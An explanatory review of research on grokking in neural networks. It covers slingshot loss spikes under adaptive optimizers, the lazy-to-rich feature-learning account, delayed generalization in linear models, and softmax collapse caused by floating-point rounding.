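# Grokking explained by training dynamics: slingshots, lazy-to-rich learning and softmax collapse

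## 2022: Grokking is reported and tied to spikes in the training loss

Grokking is when a neural network begins to perform well on test data, often suddenly, long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on part of the answer table for an arithmetic operation and tested them on the rest. The arithmetic was modular, which means that numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, in this case at 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, which gave the network no information about the number's order or size.

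When the network trained on half of the division table, its accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps (updates of the network's weights). Accuracy on the held-out equations barely changed until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. It took longer to catch up when there was less training data. On one task, composing permutations of five objects, the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, and removing another 1% of the data increased the median time by 40 to 50%.

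The explanations that followed depend on a few details of training. For every possible answer, or class, the network outputs a raw score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss, which training tries to lower, is minus the log of the correct class's probability. It depends only on the margin m, which Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, define as the correct class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits:

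loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

In exact arithmetic, the loss never reaches zero. A network that gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by raising m, and it can easily do this by increasing its weights. The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights as the length of the weight vector. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

Adam, the usual optimizer in this work, moves each weight against its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight:

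change in weight = −learning rate × averaged gradient / (recent gradient size + epsilon)

Because of the division, a weight with a tiny gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient, until its gradient falls to about the size of epsilon, a small constant that defaults to 10⁻⁸.

One widely held explanation of grokking, and the main rival to those that follow, is weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that a network first fits its data with overly large weights and generalizes once decay has slowly reduced the weight norm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) treated grokking as an example of abrupt, emergent change in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, but found that the generalizing algorithm forms gradually before test accuracy jumps.

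### The slingshot cycle

Power and colleagues used Adam without weight decay in their main run, so weight decay can't explain why that network eventually generalized. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated that setting and recorded what happened inside the network during the long period when the accuracy curves were flat. Their two-layer transformer had about 450,000 parameters and learned modular division under Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001, the default epsilon and 512 equations per step. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy, measured on held-out equations, began to rise only after step 100,000.

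In between, the weight norm of the last layer went through a repeating cycle. Some time after the network had fitted its data, the norm started to grow fast while the training loss stayed low. Then the network abruptly misclassified training examples it had long classified correctly, and the loss spiked. The norm leveled off, the loss fluctuated wildly for a while, and eventually the norm started growing again. Thilak and colleagues call one full cycle, from the start of the growth to the plateau, a slingshot. Validation accuracy tended to jump when the norm switched from growth to plateau, and the late rise that Power and colleagues had reported also happened at this switch.

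Soudry and colleagues had already proved that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the weight norm keeps growing logarithmically while the classifier slowly turns toward the boundary farthest from the training points. Others had extended the result to optimizers like Adam. Thilak and colleagues considered this as an explanation of grokking, since it allows test accuracy to improve long after the model fits the training data. But the theory describes slow, steady progress and doesn't explain why the norm would grow in bursts or the loss would spike.

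Thilak and colleagues also measured how much the output of each transformer layer, its features, changed from one step to the next, relative to the size of that output. The features hardly changed during the growth phase, then changed fast at the switch to the plateau. So for much of the wait before generalization, the network was enlarging its last layer on top of an almost fixed internal representation, which mostly makes existing answers more confident. The representation changed in bursts, and these changes accumulated. For addition, multiplication and division, the weights below the last layer turned farther from their initial direction in runs with slingshots than in runs without them.

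### High curvature as the suspected trigger

Thilak and colleagues say they "lack a satisfactory theoretical explanation" of the cycle. They hypothesize that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes sharply curved, and that Adam, by enlarging small gradients, then throws the weights into a different region.

Curvature means how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where it is high, an ordinary-sized step overshoots the bottom of a valley and can land higher on the far side. Cohen and colleagues had earlier found that plain gradient descent tends to push the curvature up to the largest value at which training stays stable. Thilak and colleagues asked what that limit would be for an optimizer that divides by the size of the gradient.

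They worked it out for a quadratic loss, a bowl with the same curvature everywhere, and for a simplified Adam that divides the current gradient by its own size plus epsilon. One dimension is enough to see the argument. Let the curvature be c and let the weight sit at distance d from the minimum. The gradient is then c × d, and one step gives

new d = d × (1 − learning rate × c / (|c × d| + epsilon))

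Very close to the minimum, |c × d| all but vanishes and the factor in brackets becomes 1 − learning rate × c / epsilon. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

c < 2 × epsilon / learning rate

Farther from the minimum, the denominator is larger and the factor is milder, so a curvature below the bound guarantees convergence from any starting point. With many weights, the largest curvature in any direction replaces c.

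At a learning rate of 0.001, the bound on curvature is 0.00002 for the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for an epsilon of 10⁻⁵. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate tolerates a curvature of up to 2,000. A network trained with Adam and a tiny epsilon could therefore settle only in an extremely flat minimum, and Thilak and colleagues suspect that slingshots occur when it doesn't find one.

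Above the bound, the single weight does not diverge, because dividing by the gradient's size keeps every step shorter than the learning rate. It ends up oscillating across the minimum, never more than half a learning rate away from it. The example explains why a weight keeps moving, but it does not show that hundreds of thousands of weights, on a surface whose curvature varies, would move far enough to ruin a perfect fit.

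For direct evidence, Thilak and colleagues measured the curvature along the direction of each update on four arithmetic tasks (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). It peaked briefly whenever the norm levelled off. This timing fits the hypothesis, but the peak could as easily be a consequence of the loss spike, which brings misclassified examples and large gradients. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) provides stronger evidence because its observation comes from the quiet stretch between two slingshots, when the gradient is almost zero but the curvature in one direction is far higher than in all the others.

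There is also a theoretical objection. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which traces the spikes to rounding error in the loss calculation, cites an argument by Ma and colleagues that under cross-entropy the curvature vanishes late in training. If so, training should become more stable over time.

### Changing epsilon

The hypothesis is easy to test by raising epsilon. A larger epsilon permits more curvature, so a large enough value should eliminate the slingshots.

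On modular division, with everything else held fixed, the smallest epsilon gave the most slingshots and the earliest grokking. With epsilon at 10⁻⁵, the loss had no spikes and the network showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 updates. Every run in the sweep that grokked also had slingshots. Thilak and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied epsilon on other operations and other splits between training and validation data. Training on each of another 18 arithmetic datasets produced both slingshots and generalization.

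However, the epsilon at which the spikes stop is not the same in every setup. On an artificial problem with eight classes, where only 3 of the 128 input dimensions carried information, a small fully connected network reached its best validation accuracy with an epsilon of 10⁻⁵, and that run had slingshots.

On that artificial problem, slingshots appeared even when Thilak and colleagues switched off both of Adam's running averages, which reduces Adam to the simplified update of the quadratic example. So at least in that network, the spikes did not depend on a running average lagging behind a suddenly growing gradient.

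### Images and other optimizers

Outside arithmetic, the main test was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Thilak and colleagues trained a 12-layer vision transformer on subsets of 10,000 to 50,000 images at three learning rates. The best test accuracy usually came after the slingshots began, though for some combinations of learning rate and data it came before the first one. In a run on all 50,000 images, test accuracy peaked in the epochs (passes through the data) after a slingshot, and the highest value came very late.

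A rise in accuracy after a network's first slingshot is weak evidence that the slingshot caused it, because the network has also trained for longer by then, and longer training can raise accuracy by itself.

Thilak and colleagues observed slingshots when training on subsets of 200 or 1,000 images in a vision transformer, convolutional networks with and without batch normalization, a six-layer fully connected network and a six-layer linear network. They expected no generalization from so few images and looked only at the training curves. The results show that the spikes can occur without a transformer or an arithmetic task.

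Whether slingshots appeared depended on the optimizer. Adam, AdamW (Adam with weight decay as a separate term) and RMSProp all produced them, and all three divide by the recent size of the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't divide by gradient size, produced none, with or without momentum. Adagrad also produced none. It divides by a total over all past gradients, which never shrinks, so it cannot lengthen its steps again when gradients fade. This result fits the idea that enlarging small gradients causes slingshots.

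Thilak and colleagues also trained on modular division using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, at three learning rates. They ran it for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as Adam, and saw no slingshots and no generalization. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues later obtained grokking with plain gradient descent in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), so the failure to generalize is not universal.

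### Whether the spikes cause the generalization

Spikes and grokking occurred together, and changing epsilon changed both. The sweep does not establish that spikes cause generalization, because epsilon also affects how fast the network learns from small gradients. If a weight's gradient has held steady at 10⁻⁷, which is plausible once the network fits the training data, Adam moves the weight by 91% of the learning rate per step with an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, but by only 1% with an epsilon of 10⁻⁵. With the larger epsilon, the network learns about ninety times more slowly with or without spikes, so 500,000 updates may have been too few for it to generalize.

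A cleaner test would change the spikes without changing epsilon. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* describes one attempt, which capped the length of the gradient during training. The spikes shrank, and the model still generalized, but later. Capping the gradient can also slow learning in general, so the delay could again come from either the smaller spikes or slower learning overall.

The appendix to Thilak and colleagues' own paper contains some of the best evidence that the spikes aren't necessary for grokking. When they added weight decay and made it stronger, the slingshots and the long delay disappeared and validation accuracy rose early, although the loss curves stayed unstable. They also rescaled the last layer's weights and inputs to length one, so that neither could grow. With a well-chosen scale for the logits, the network then grokked modular division with no instability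 in training. They concluded that limiting the growth of weight norms may matter most, and that slingshots do this accidentally and inefficiently.

Nanda and colleagues came to a similar view because many of their one-layer transformers grokked under weight decay without any slingshots. Thilak and colleagues' claim still stands for training without regularization, and they maintain it for that setting in the 2024 journal version, *The Slingshot Effect*, which says that grokking occurs mostly at the onset of slingshots and does not occur without them.

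Unnecessary spikes might still help when they happen. *the slingshot helps with learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on a network with one hidden layer that had to learn whether 3 unknown bits out of 40 contain an odd or even number of ones. Over 100 runs, the median log ratio of test loss after a slingshot to test loss before it was −0.44. Over equally long stretches without a slingshot, it was −0.04, a statistically significant difference. The post then replaced slingshots with jumps of the same length in random directions. These gave −0.37, which is not significantly different from the result for slingshots. Much of the benefit may therefore come from any large move away from a poor solution.

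How far this carries over to modular division is uncertain. The parity runs used AdamW with weight decay. Slingshots did not appear there with plain Adam or with weight decay set to zero, although that is the setting in which Thilak and colleagues found them. The post suggests that late training under adaptive optimizers has several sources of instability, which happen to look similar on the loss curve.

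## 2023: Late feature learning as the cause of the delay

Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots only under optimizers that divide by the recent size of the gradient. Grokking under plain gradient descent therefore needs another explanation, and Kumar and colleagues proposed one in 2023. In their account, a network first fits its training data using the features it started with. It generalizes later, once it has learned features that suit the task. They call this a transition from lazy to rich training.

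### The lazy regime

Suppose a network's weights start at w₀ and training moves them only a short way. Its output for an input x then stays close to a straight-line approximation:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + g(x) · (w − w₀)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at the start of training. Each entry measures how sensitive the output for x is to a small change in one weight. In the lazy regime, this gradient stays fixed, so the network is a linear model in its weights. It can still compute a nonlinear function of x, but training can only adjust how much each feature in g(x) contributes. In the rich regime, training also changes these features.

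A lazy network generalizes by similarity. A gradient step on a training example x moves the weights along g(x), which changes the output for another input x′ in proportion to

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network. If K is large for two inputs, learning the answer for one shifts the network's answer for the other. With a squared-error loss, a fully lazy network ends up at the solution of kernel regression, a standard statistical method that predicts from these similarities. If the similarities are wrong for the task, further lazy training doesn't help.

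Training stays lazy for longer when the weights have to move less relative to their size. Take a model with two weights whose output is u × v. The gradient for u is v, and the gradient for v is u. If both weights start at 10, raising the output by 1 takes them to about 10.05, and the gradients change by 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, the same rise in output takes them to about 1.005, and the gradients grow about tenfold. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for larger models, in which each feature barely has to move to fit the target when the initial weights are large.

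Multiplying the network's output by a large factor alpha has the same effect, because a tiny change in the weights then changes the output a lot. In a two-layer network, Kumar and colleagues found that laziness depends on alpha times the square of the initial weight scale, so doubling the initial weights is roughly equivalent to quadrupling alpha. When they varied alpha, they also divided the learning rate by alpha squared to avoid changing the speed of early training.

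Kumar and colleagues reinterpret the *Omnigrok* finding that large initial weights produce grokking. They argue that large weights matter because they make the network lazy, not because solutions that generalize must have small weights.

### A network that learns a quadratic function

Kumar and colleagues name three conditions for grokking. The network's initial features must be poorly suited to the task. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough that the network can fit it without generalizing. Training must also begin in the lazy regime.

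They show how these conditions interact in a small two-layer network. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum h of the D inputs and outputs h + (b/2)h², so b controls how much of the output is quadratic. The network averages the hidden units' outputs and multiplies the result by alpha. The target, ½(β · x)², is purely quadratic and depends only on the input's component along one direction β, which the network has to learn.

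The eigenvalues of the initial kernel measure how strongly it favors each type of function. To learn a function of a given type, kernel regression needs a number of training examples roughly equal to one divided by the eigenvalue. For linear functions the eigenvalue is 1/D. For quadratic functions, the paper's main text gives 2b/D², while its formula for the kernel and its appendix lead to 2b²/D². With D = 100 and b = 0.25, a lazy network would need on the order of 20,000 examples by the first formula and 80,000 by the second. A rich network, which learns features, needs a number that grows roughly in proportion to D. A lazy network therefore fails at a wide range of training set sizes where a rich one can succeed.

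The test loss splits into three terms. Let w̄ be the average of the hidden units' weight vectors, and let M be the average of the matrices wwᵀ, which records the directions in which those vectors point. Then

test loss = ¼(|β|²/D − alpha × b × Tr M/D)² + |alpha × b × M − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + alpha² × |w̄|²/D

The first term is an error in the overall size of the weights. Tr M, the sum of M's diagonal entries, measures that size. The second is misalignment, which is large when the weight vectors don't point along β. The third is the linear part of the network's output, which should be zero because the target has no linear part.

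Early in training, the third term rises. The kernel strongly favors linear functions, so the network fits the training examples partly with a linear function that happens to match them, and the test loss goes up. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weight vectors begin to turn toward β. The misalignment term falls, the linear part shrinks, and the test loss drops long after the training loss did.

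The same calculation suggests why the network doesn't stay lazy. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance that the weights travel is about

yᵀK⁻¹y

where y is the list of training labels and K is the table of similarities between training examples. Inverting K divides each component of the labels by its eigenvalue. Labels that the kernel finds hard therefore force the weights to travel far, and the straight-line approximation breaks down. In the experiments, a smaller b made the delay longer but the final test loss lower. Poor initial features forced the network to learn better ones.

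The effect of training set size matched the prediction. With 50 examples, the linear part never went away and the network did worse than random. With 120, the network grokked. With 500, the linear part stayed small throughout and there was no long delay.

### Experiments on addition, images and artificial labels

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the addition table as training data. They used plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose.

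So grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm or slingshots, though the experiment doesn't show whether slingshots matter under Adam without weight decay. The delay was also much shorter than in Power and colleagues' division task. In a run of this kind, training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs and the network generalized at 3,000 to 4,000, whereas in the division task generalizing took closer to a thousand times as long as fitting the training data.

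Kumar and colleagues next varied alpha in settings where others had already found grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had produced grokking on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues kept those weights and lowered alpha. The delay shrank steadily and was gone at an alpha of 0.0001. They found the same trend in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, which learns modular addition with AdamW and cross-entropy. There the delay was gone at an alpha of 0.15.

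In that transformer, weight decay and alpha had opposite effects on the delay. With alpha at 0.5, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay. Raising alpha to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay ends lazy training by shrinking every weight regardless of its role, which disturbs the fixed features.

A third kind of experiment kept alpha fixed and changed the labels. Kumar and colleagues generated random inputs, computed the initial kernel and used its eigenvectors as labels, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. With the first eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. The network grokked with the 70th and never generalized from that amount of data with the 100th. This is good evidence for the role of the initial features, since the inputs and the architecture stayed the same.

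### Proofs of a late switch

These experiments show that laziness affects the delay but don't predict its length. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) derives when the switch happens in networks with large initial weights and a little weight decay. The theorem covers networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is usually the number of layers.

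Suppose the initial weights are s times a standard size, and weight decay has strength λ. Lyu and colleagues prove that for a long time the weight vector shrinks as s × e^(−λt) while its direction hardly changes. The output then carries a factor of (s × e^(−λt))^L. As long as this factor is large, a tiny turn of the weight vector is enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy even though its weight norm is falling. The factor stops being large when s × e^(−λt) is about 1, which happens at

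t ≈ log(s)/λ

The network still makes the same predictions as the kernel method until shortly before this time. Soon after, it approaches a solution with a small weight norm or, in classification, a large margin relative to its weight norm. For very large s, the switch is brief compared with the wait before it, which would explain why test accuracy can jump instead of rising gradually.

The clearest example is a rescaled 97-by-97 multiplication table, where the model is trained on 5% of the entries. The kernel solution fits those entries and predicts zero for the rest. The late solution favors matrices with a simple structure, and a multiplication table has the simplest possible structure because each entry is a row number times a column number. The training loss reached its minimum in about 10 steps, and the test loss fell after about a million. With the settings used (s = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and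 a learning rate of 0.1), the formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is too early by a factor of four but a fair estimate for a theorem about very large s.

Late training can raise or lower test accuracy, depending on whether the task suits the solutions it favors. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suited the kernel solution instead. The network reached 100% test accuracy early, but after much more training its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. They call this "misgrokking".

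Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) dropped the requirement of a lazy start in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They prove that training with very small weight decay λ has two phases. The weights first follow nearly the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of solutions where the loss has stopped falling. At a time of about 1/λ, they begin to drift along that set toward a smaller weight norm. In one experiment, a model had to complete a 20-by-20 matrix from half of its entries. It fitted those entries almost at once, but with a needlessly complex matrix. During the drift, all but three of the matrix's components faded away, and those three matched the true ones.

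Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that neither theorem fully proves grokking. Lyu and colleagues show that the network approaches a point that meets a necessary condition for the best solution, so the point may not be the best solution. Boursier and colleagues don't prove that the first solution generalizes badly or that the second generalizes well. Their theorem also excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit.

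Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, regression can't grok without weight decay. This conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' quadratic example, probably because the two papers describe different moments in training. Once a squared-error loss is exactly zero, its gradient is zero too, and only something like weight decay can still change the weights. Without it, the network has to learn its features while some training error remains. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, the training loss was low but not zero when the features began to improve. In the modular addition run, it was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%.

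### Grokking in models with fixed features

Late feature learning isn't the only cause of grokking, because models that can't change their features can also grok. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model, whose features are fixed, to reproduce the outputs of another linear model on random inputs. They counted a prediction as correct when its squared error was below a fixed threshold. Test accuracy rose well after training accuracy.

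The cause is the limited training set, in which the inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Errors in the directions with little variation add little to the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they count fully on new data. If r is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, then

delay ≈ log(1/(1 − √r)) / (2 × learning rate × (1 − √r)²)

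Raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the delay about 1,400 times as long. The test loss falls smoothly, and the jump in accuracy is an artifact of the threshold, so Levi and colleagues don't conclude that the model suddenly understands anything.

Kumar and colleagues make the same criticism of a task from *Omnigrok* in which one network imitates another, although they also use this task as evidence for the effect of alpha. The training and test losses fall together, and whether the network appears to grok depends on the choice of threshold. They prefer a stricter definition of grokking, in which the training loss drops while the test loss at first does not. The linear model of Levi and colleagues doesn't meet this definition.

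Other models with fixed features are harder to dismiss. Xu and colleagues studied linear regression with weight decay and more features than training examples. The examples then don't constrain the weight vector in some directions, where each step only multiplies the weights by 1 − learning rate × λ, with λ the weight decay strength. The random starting weights in those directions cause errors on new data until weight decay has removed them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, halving them takes about 69,000 steps. Xu and colleagues prove that the training loss falls early, while the test loss stays high long afterward but eventually becomes as small as desired. They can make the delay arbitrarily long by reducing weight decay.

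Weight decay isn't essential in linear models either. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, analyzed a linear classifier under plain gradient descent, with no threshold that could create an artificial jump. The classifier has a bias, a constant added to its score, which should be zero in their task. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the loss. If one class has more of these than the other, they push the bias away from zero and shift the boundary. The other weights eventually grow large enough to make the bias negligible, but they grow only logarithmically, so the correction takes a very long time. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes another long delay without weight decay or slingshots. It arises when a linear boundary can almost separate the training data from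 the origin. If the boundary can fully separate them, the model overfits permanently. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking even outside gradient-trained networks, in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between data points.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, offer a way to connect these cases with lazy and rich training. Their model receives one weak input that always reveals the label and hundreds of strong inputs that are pure noise. It quickly fits most of the training data by using chance patterns in the noise. The weight on the informative input is a product of two parameters, so it grows slowly at first, and the time it needs is inversely proportional to the strength of that input. The delay occurs without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents generalization. When there are nearly as many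 noise inputs as training examples, generalization is delayed further because the weights remaining on the noise inputs reduce test accuracy even after the model has learned the informative input.

Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may be another case of a fast process that fits the data and a slow one that generalizes. The linear models support this broader view. Feature learning is one possible slow process, but the decay of leftover weights and the correction of a misplaced boundary can also cause a long delay.

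### Adaptive optimizers, deeper networks and cross-entropy

Most grokking experiments use Adam or AdamW, and the evidence for a lazy start is weaker with these optimizers. Kumar and colleagues compared Nanda and colleagues' transformer with its linear approximation. The two diverged soon after training began, so the transformer had left the lazy regime, in the strict sense, long before it grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism" and that adaptive optimizers remain poorly understood.

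The alpha sweep on that transformer is also harder to interpret than the one in the quadratic example. Under cross-entropy, alpha multiplies the logits, so it changes how confident the network's predictions are as well as how lazy its training is. Two other results don't depend on alpha. Nam and colleagues describe work by Kunin and colleagues, who shortened the delay in a transformer by making later layers larger than earlier ones at the start, which concentrates learning in the earlier layers. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, could trigger grokking at any point in training by raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. These learning rates also changed the network's features faster. Both results link feature learning to generalization under more realistic conditions, though a higher learning rate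 speeds up other slow processes too.

A more serious limit concerns deeper networks. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the alpha sweep without weight decay. In a shallow network with a squared-error loss, changing alpha lengthened or shortened the delay, as Kumar and colleagues had found. In the same setting, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize at any alpha tested, and changing alpha affected only how long they took to fit the training data.

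Networks trained with cross-entropy and no weight decay also failed to generalize at any alpha. Prieto and colleagues trace that failure to rounding errors in the softmax, but this can't explain why the deeper squared-error networks failed, because their loss contains no softmax. Laziness can therefore account for how long some networks take to generalize, but it doesn't predict which networks will generalize at all.

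## 2025 and 2026: Rounding errors that stall learning and set off the spikes

The rounding error behind this failure comes from adding a very small number to 1. Most of the networks in these experiments train with 32-bit numbers, which hold 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.00000012, and adding less than half the gap between them to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. The spacing is much finer near zero, so the format can hold 0.00000003 by itself and loses it only when it is added to 1.

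Barron and colleagues give an example with three classes whose logits are 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The margin is 18 − log 2, or about 17.3. To prevent overflow, standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all three, which leaves 0, −18 and −18. Their exponentials are 1, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The sum should be 1.00000003, but it rounds to 1. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, so the loss is exactly 0.

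The gradient for each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. The correct class's gradient should be about −3 × 10⁻⁸, but the software returns 0. Each wrong class keeps its gradient of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, because the numerator of its probability is just that small number, not a sum with 1. Prieto and colleagues named this error softmax collapse.

Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the margin at which it begins. With b binary digits, e^(−m) vanishes from the sum when it is smaller than 2^(−b), which means

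m > b × log 2

The limit is about 16.6 for 32-bit numbers and 36.7 for 64-bit numbers. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models, it is only 5.5. A network using bfloat16 reaches the limit when it gives the correct class a probability of 99.6%, compared with 99.999994% in 32-bit arithmetic. Liu and colleagues put the 32-bit limit at about 16 because they count the whole gap between 1 and the next number the format can represent, instead of half of it.

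### Why the logits keep growing

Prieto and colleagues found that after a network has fitted its training data, training reaches these margins largely by scaling up all the logits together, which changes no prediction. For instance, doubling the logits 4.5, −4.5 and −4.5 gives the logits in the example above and lowers the loss from 0.00025 to 0.00000003.

They call this naïve loss minimization. In a network without bias terms, lengthening the weight vector without changing its direction scales up the logits. In the other networks they studied, lengthening the last layer's weights does the same. Soon after the networks had fitted their training data, the updates pointed largely in the direction that lengthens the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the update and the current weights reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the update only lengthened them.

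The usual grokking tasks make this more likely because they are easy to memorize. Prieto and colleagues normally gave each number in modular addition its own input, which makes the examples easy to tell apart. When they replaced these inputs with random 14-digit binary codes, the examples became harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together without regularization.

To see what collapse does to learning, they trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and counted the collapsed training examples at every epoch. With 40% of the addition table as training data, collapse came before test accuracy had risen, and even 64-bit arithmetic didn't produce grokking. With more data, the network began to generalize but stopped improving when collapse set in. The more precise the softmax (16, 32 or 64 bits), the later this happened and the higher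 the test accuracy.

They also imitated collapse in a network that was already generalizing. From epoch 6,000 they multiplied the correct class's logit by zero, which removes its gradient, and learning stopped. This is a rough imitation, since it can also make the wrong classes' gradients much larger than in a real collapse. In a more informative check, they found that collapse also ended generalization under gradient descent with a learning rate that rose as the gradients shrank, so the problem isn't specific to Adam.

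### StableMax and weight decay

If collapse is what prevents grokking, a loss that avoids it should allow grokking without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues built one by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

StableMax divides each class's s(x) by the total over all classes. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the values of s(x) are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct class gets a probability of 98%, instead of the 100% that softmax gives in 32-bit arithmetic. With logits in this pattern, the correct class's logit must reach about 5,800 before the other classes are lost to rounding in a 32-bit sum, compared with 8.7 for softmax.

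With StableMax and no weight decay, the network grokked on three standard tasks, including modular addition, where it had stayed at chance with softmax. Its weight norm rose substantially, so here too grokking didn't need a falling norm. StableMax is less useful as a general replacement for softmax. It lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9% in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right word is among the model's five best guesses) from 60.5% to 51.9% in a small language model.

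Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay works because it pulls the weights in the opposite direction to naïve loss minimization, which scales them up. At first, scaling up the logits lowers the loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty. Later the two effects balance, and only updates that change the direction of the weight vector bring further improvement. This would explain why weight decay leads to generalization and why it takes a while to do so.

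They saw the change in a network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits, with its initial weights enlarged a hundredfold. Nearly all examples were in softmax collapse from the start and stayed there without weight decay. Training with weight decay reduced the share of collapsed examples, and test accuracy jumped.

### What delays grokking and what prevents it

Prieto and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. They argue that scaling up the logits delays generalization, and that collapse prevents it.

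Their own evidence about the delay is that ⊥Grad, an update rule that blocks naïve loss minimization, removes most of it. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, tests the cause more specifically. Large weights usually produce large logits, so Truong controlled the two separately in a small network trained on modular addition with weight decay. After each step, Truong rescaled the weights to a fixed norm. Truong also divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which changes the logits' scale but not the weight norm.

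In addition modulo 59, holding the weight norm 15% higher raised the median time to grok from 3,675 steps to 12,600. Dividing the logits by 1.7 at this higher norm reduced it to 3,450. The time to fit the training data stayed between 175 and 200 steps. Truong estimates that restoring the original logit scale removes 83% of the added delay in this task and 89% in addition modulo 97. This is strong evidence that, under cross-entropy, a large weight norm delays grokking mainly through its effect on the logits. With a squared-error loss, the scale of the logits hardly changed, and a higher norm still delayed grokking, but by less.

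Partial collapse doesn't always stop a network from generalizing and may even speed it up. When Truong held the norm 25% higher, 31% of the training examples collapsed in 32-bit arithmetic, but the network still grokked after about 25,000 steps. In 64-bit arithmetic, at the same norm, it had not grokked after 60,000 steps. Truong excludes this case from the main analysis as distorted by rounding.

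Prieto and colleagues have a harder time explaining Thilak and colleagues' networks, which grokked without weight decay even though their logits grew. They suggested that slingshots might keep a network from collapsing fully, but left open whether collapse causes slingshots.

### How a lost gradient becomes a loss spike

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that they could trigger slingshots in a one-layer transformer by computing the loss at lower numerical precision. They suspected that the cause was gradients rounding to zero. Liu and colleagues later worked out how this could happen.

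In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits sum to zero, because the correct class's gradient cancels those of the wrong classes. Each class's logit is its row of weights in the last layer multiplied by the features, which are the output of the layer below. Because the gradients cancel, gradient descent never changes the average of the rows. In a softmax collapse, the correct class's gradient rounds to zero while the others remain, so the average begins to drift.

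Let N be the number of classes and q the total probability of the wrong classes. When every example has collapsed, one step of gradient descent gives approximately

change in average row = −(learning rate × q / N) × average features

change in average features = −learning rate × q × average row

Each average pushes the other in the opposite direction, so they end up pointing away from each other. Both grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1 + learning rate × q/√N per step. Liu and colleagues call this numerical feature inflation. Their proof assumes that examples of the same class have almost identical features, that the features can move freely, and that q hardly changes during this growth.

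The formula also suggests why slingshots need an optimizer like Adam. With 97 classes, q at 3 × 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.001, the averages would need more than 300 billion steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. With Adam, the effective learning rate for tiny gradients can approach 100,000, which is 0.001 divided by an epsilon of 10⁻⁸. At that rate, the same growth takes about 3,300 steps.

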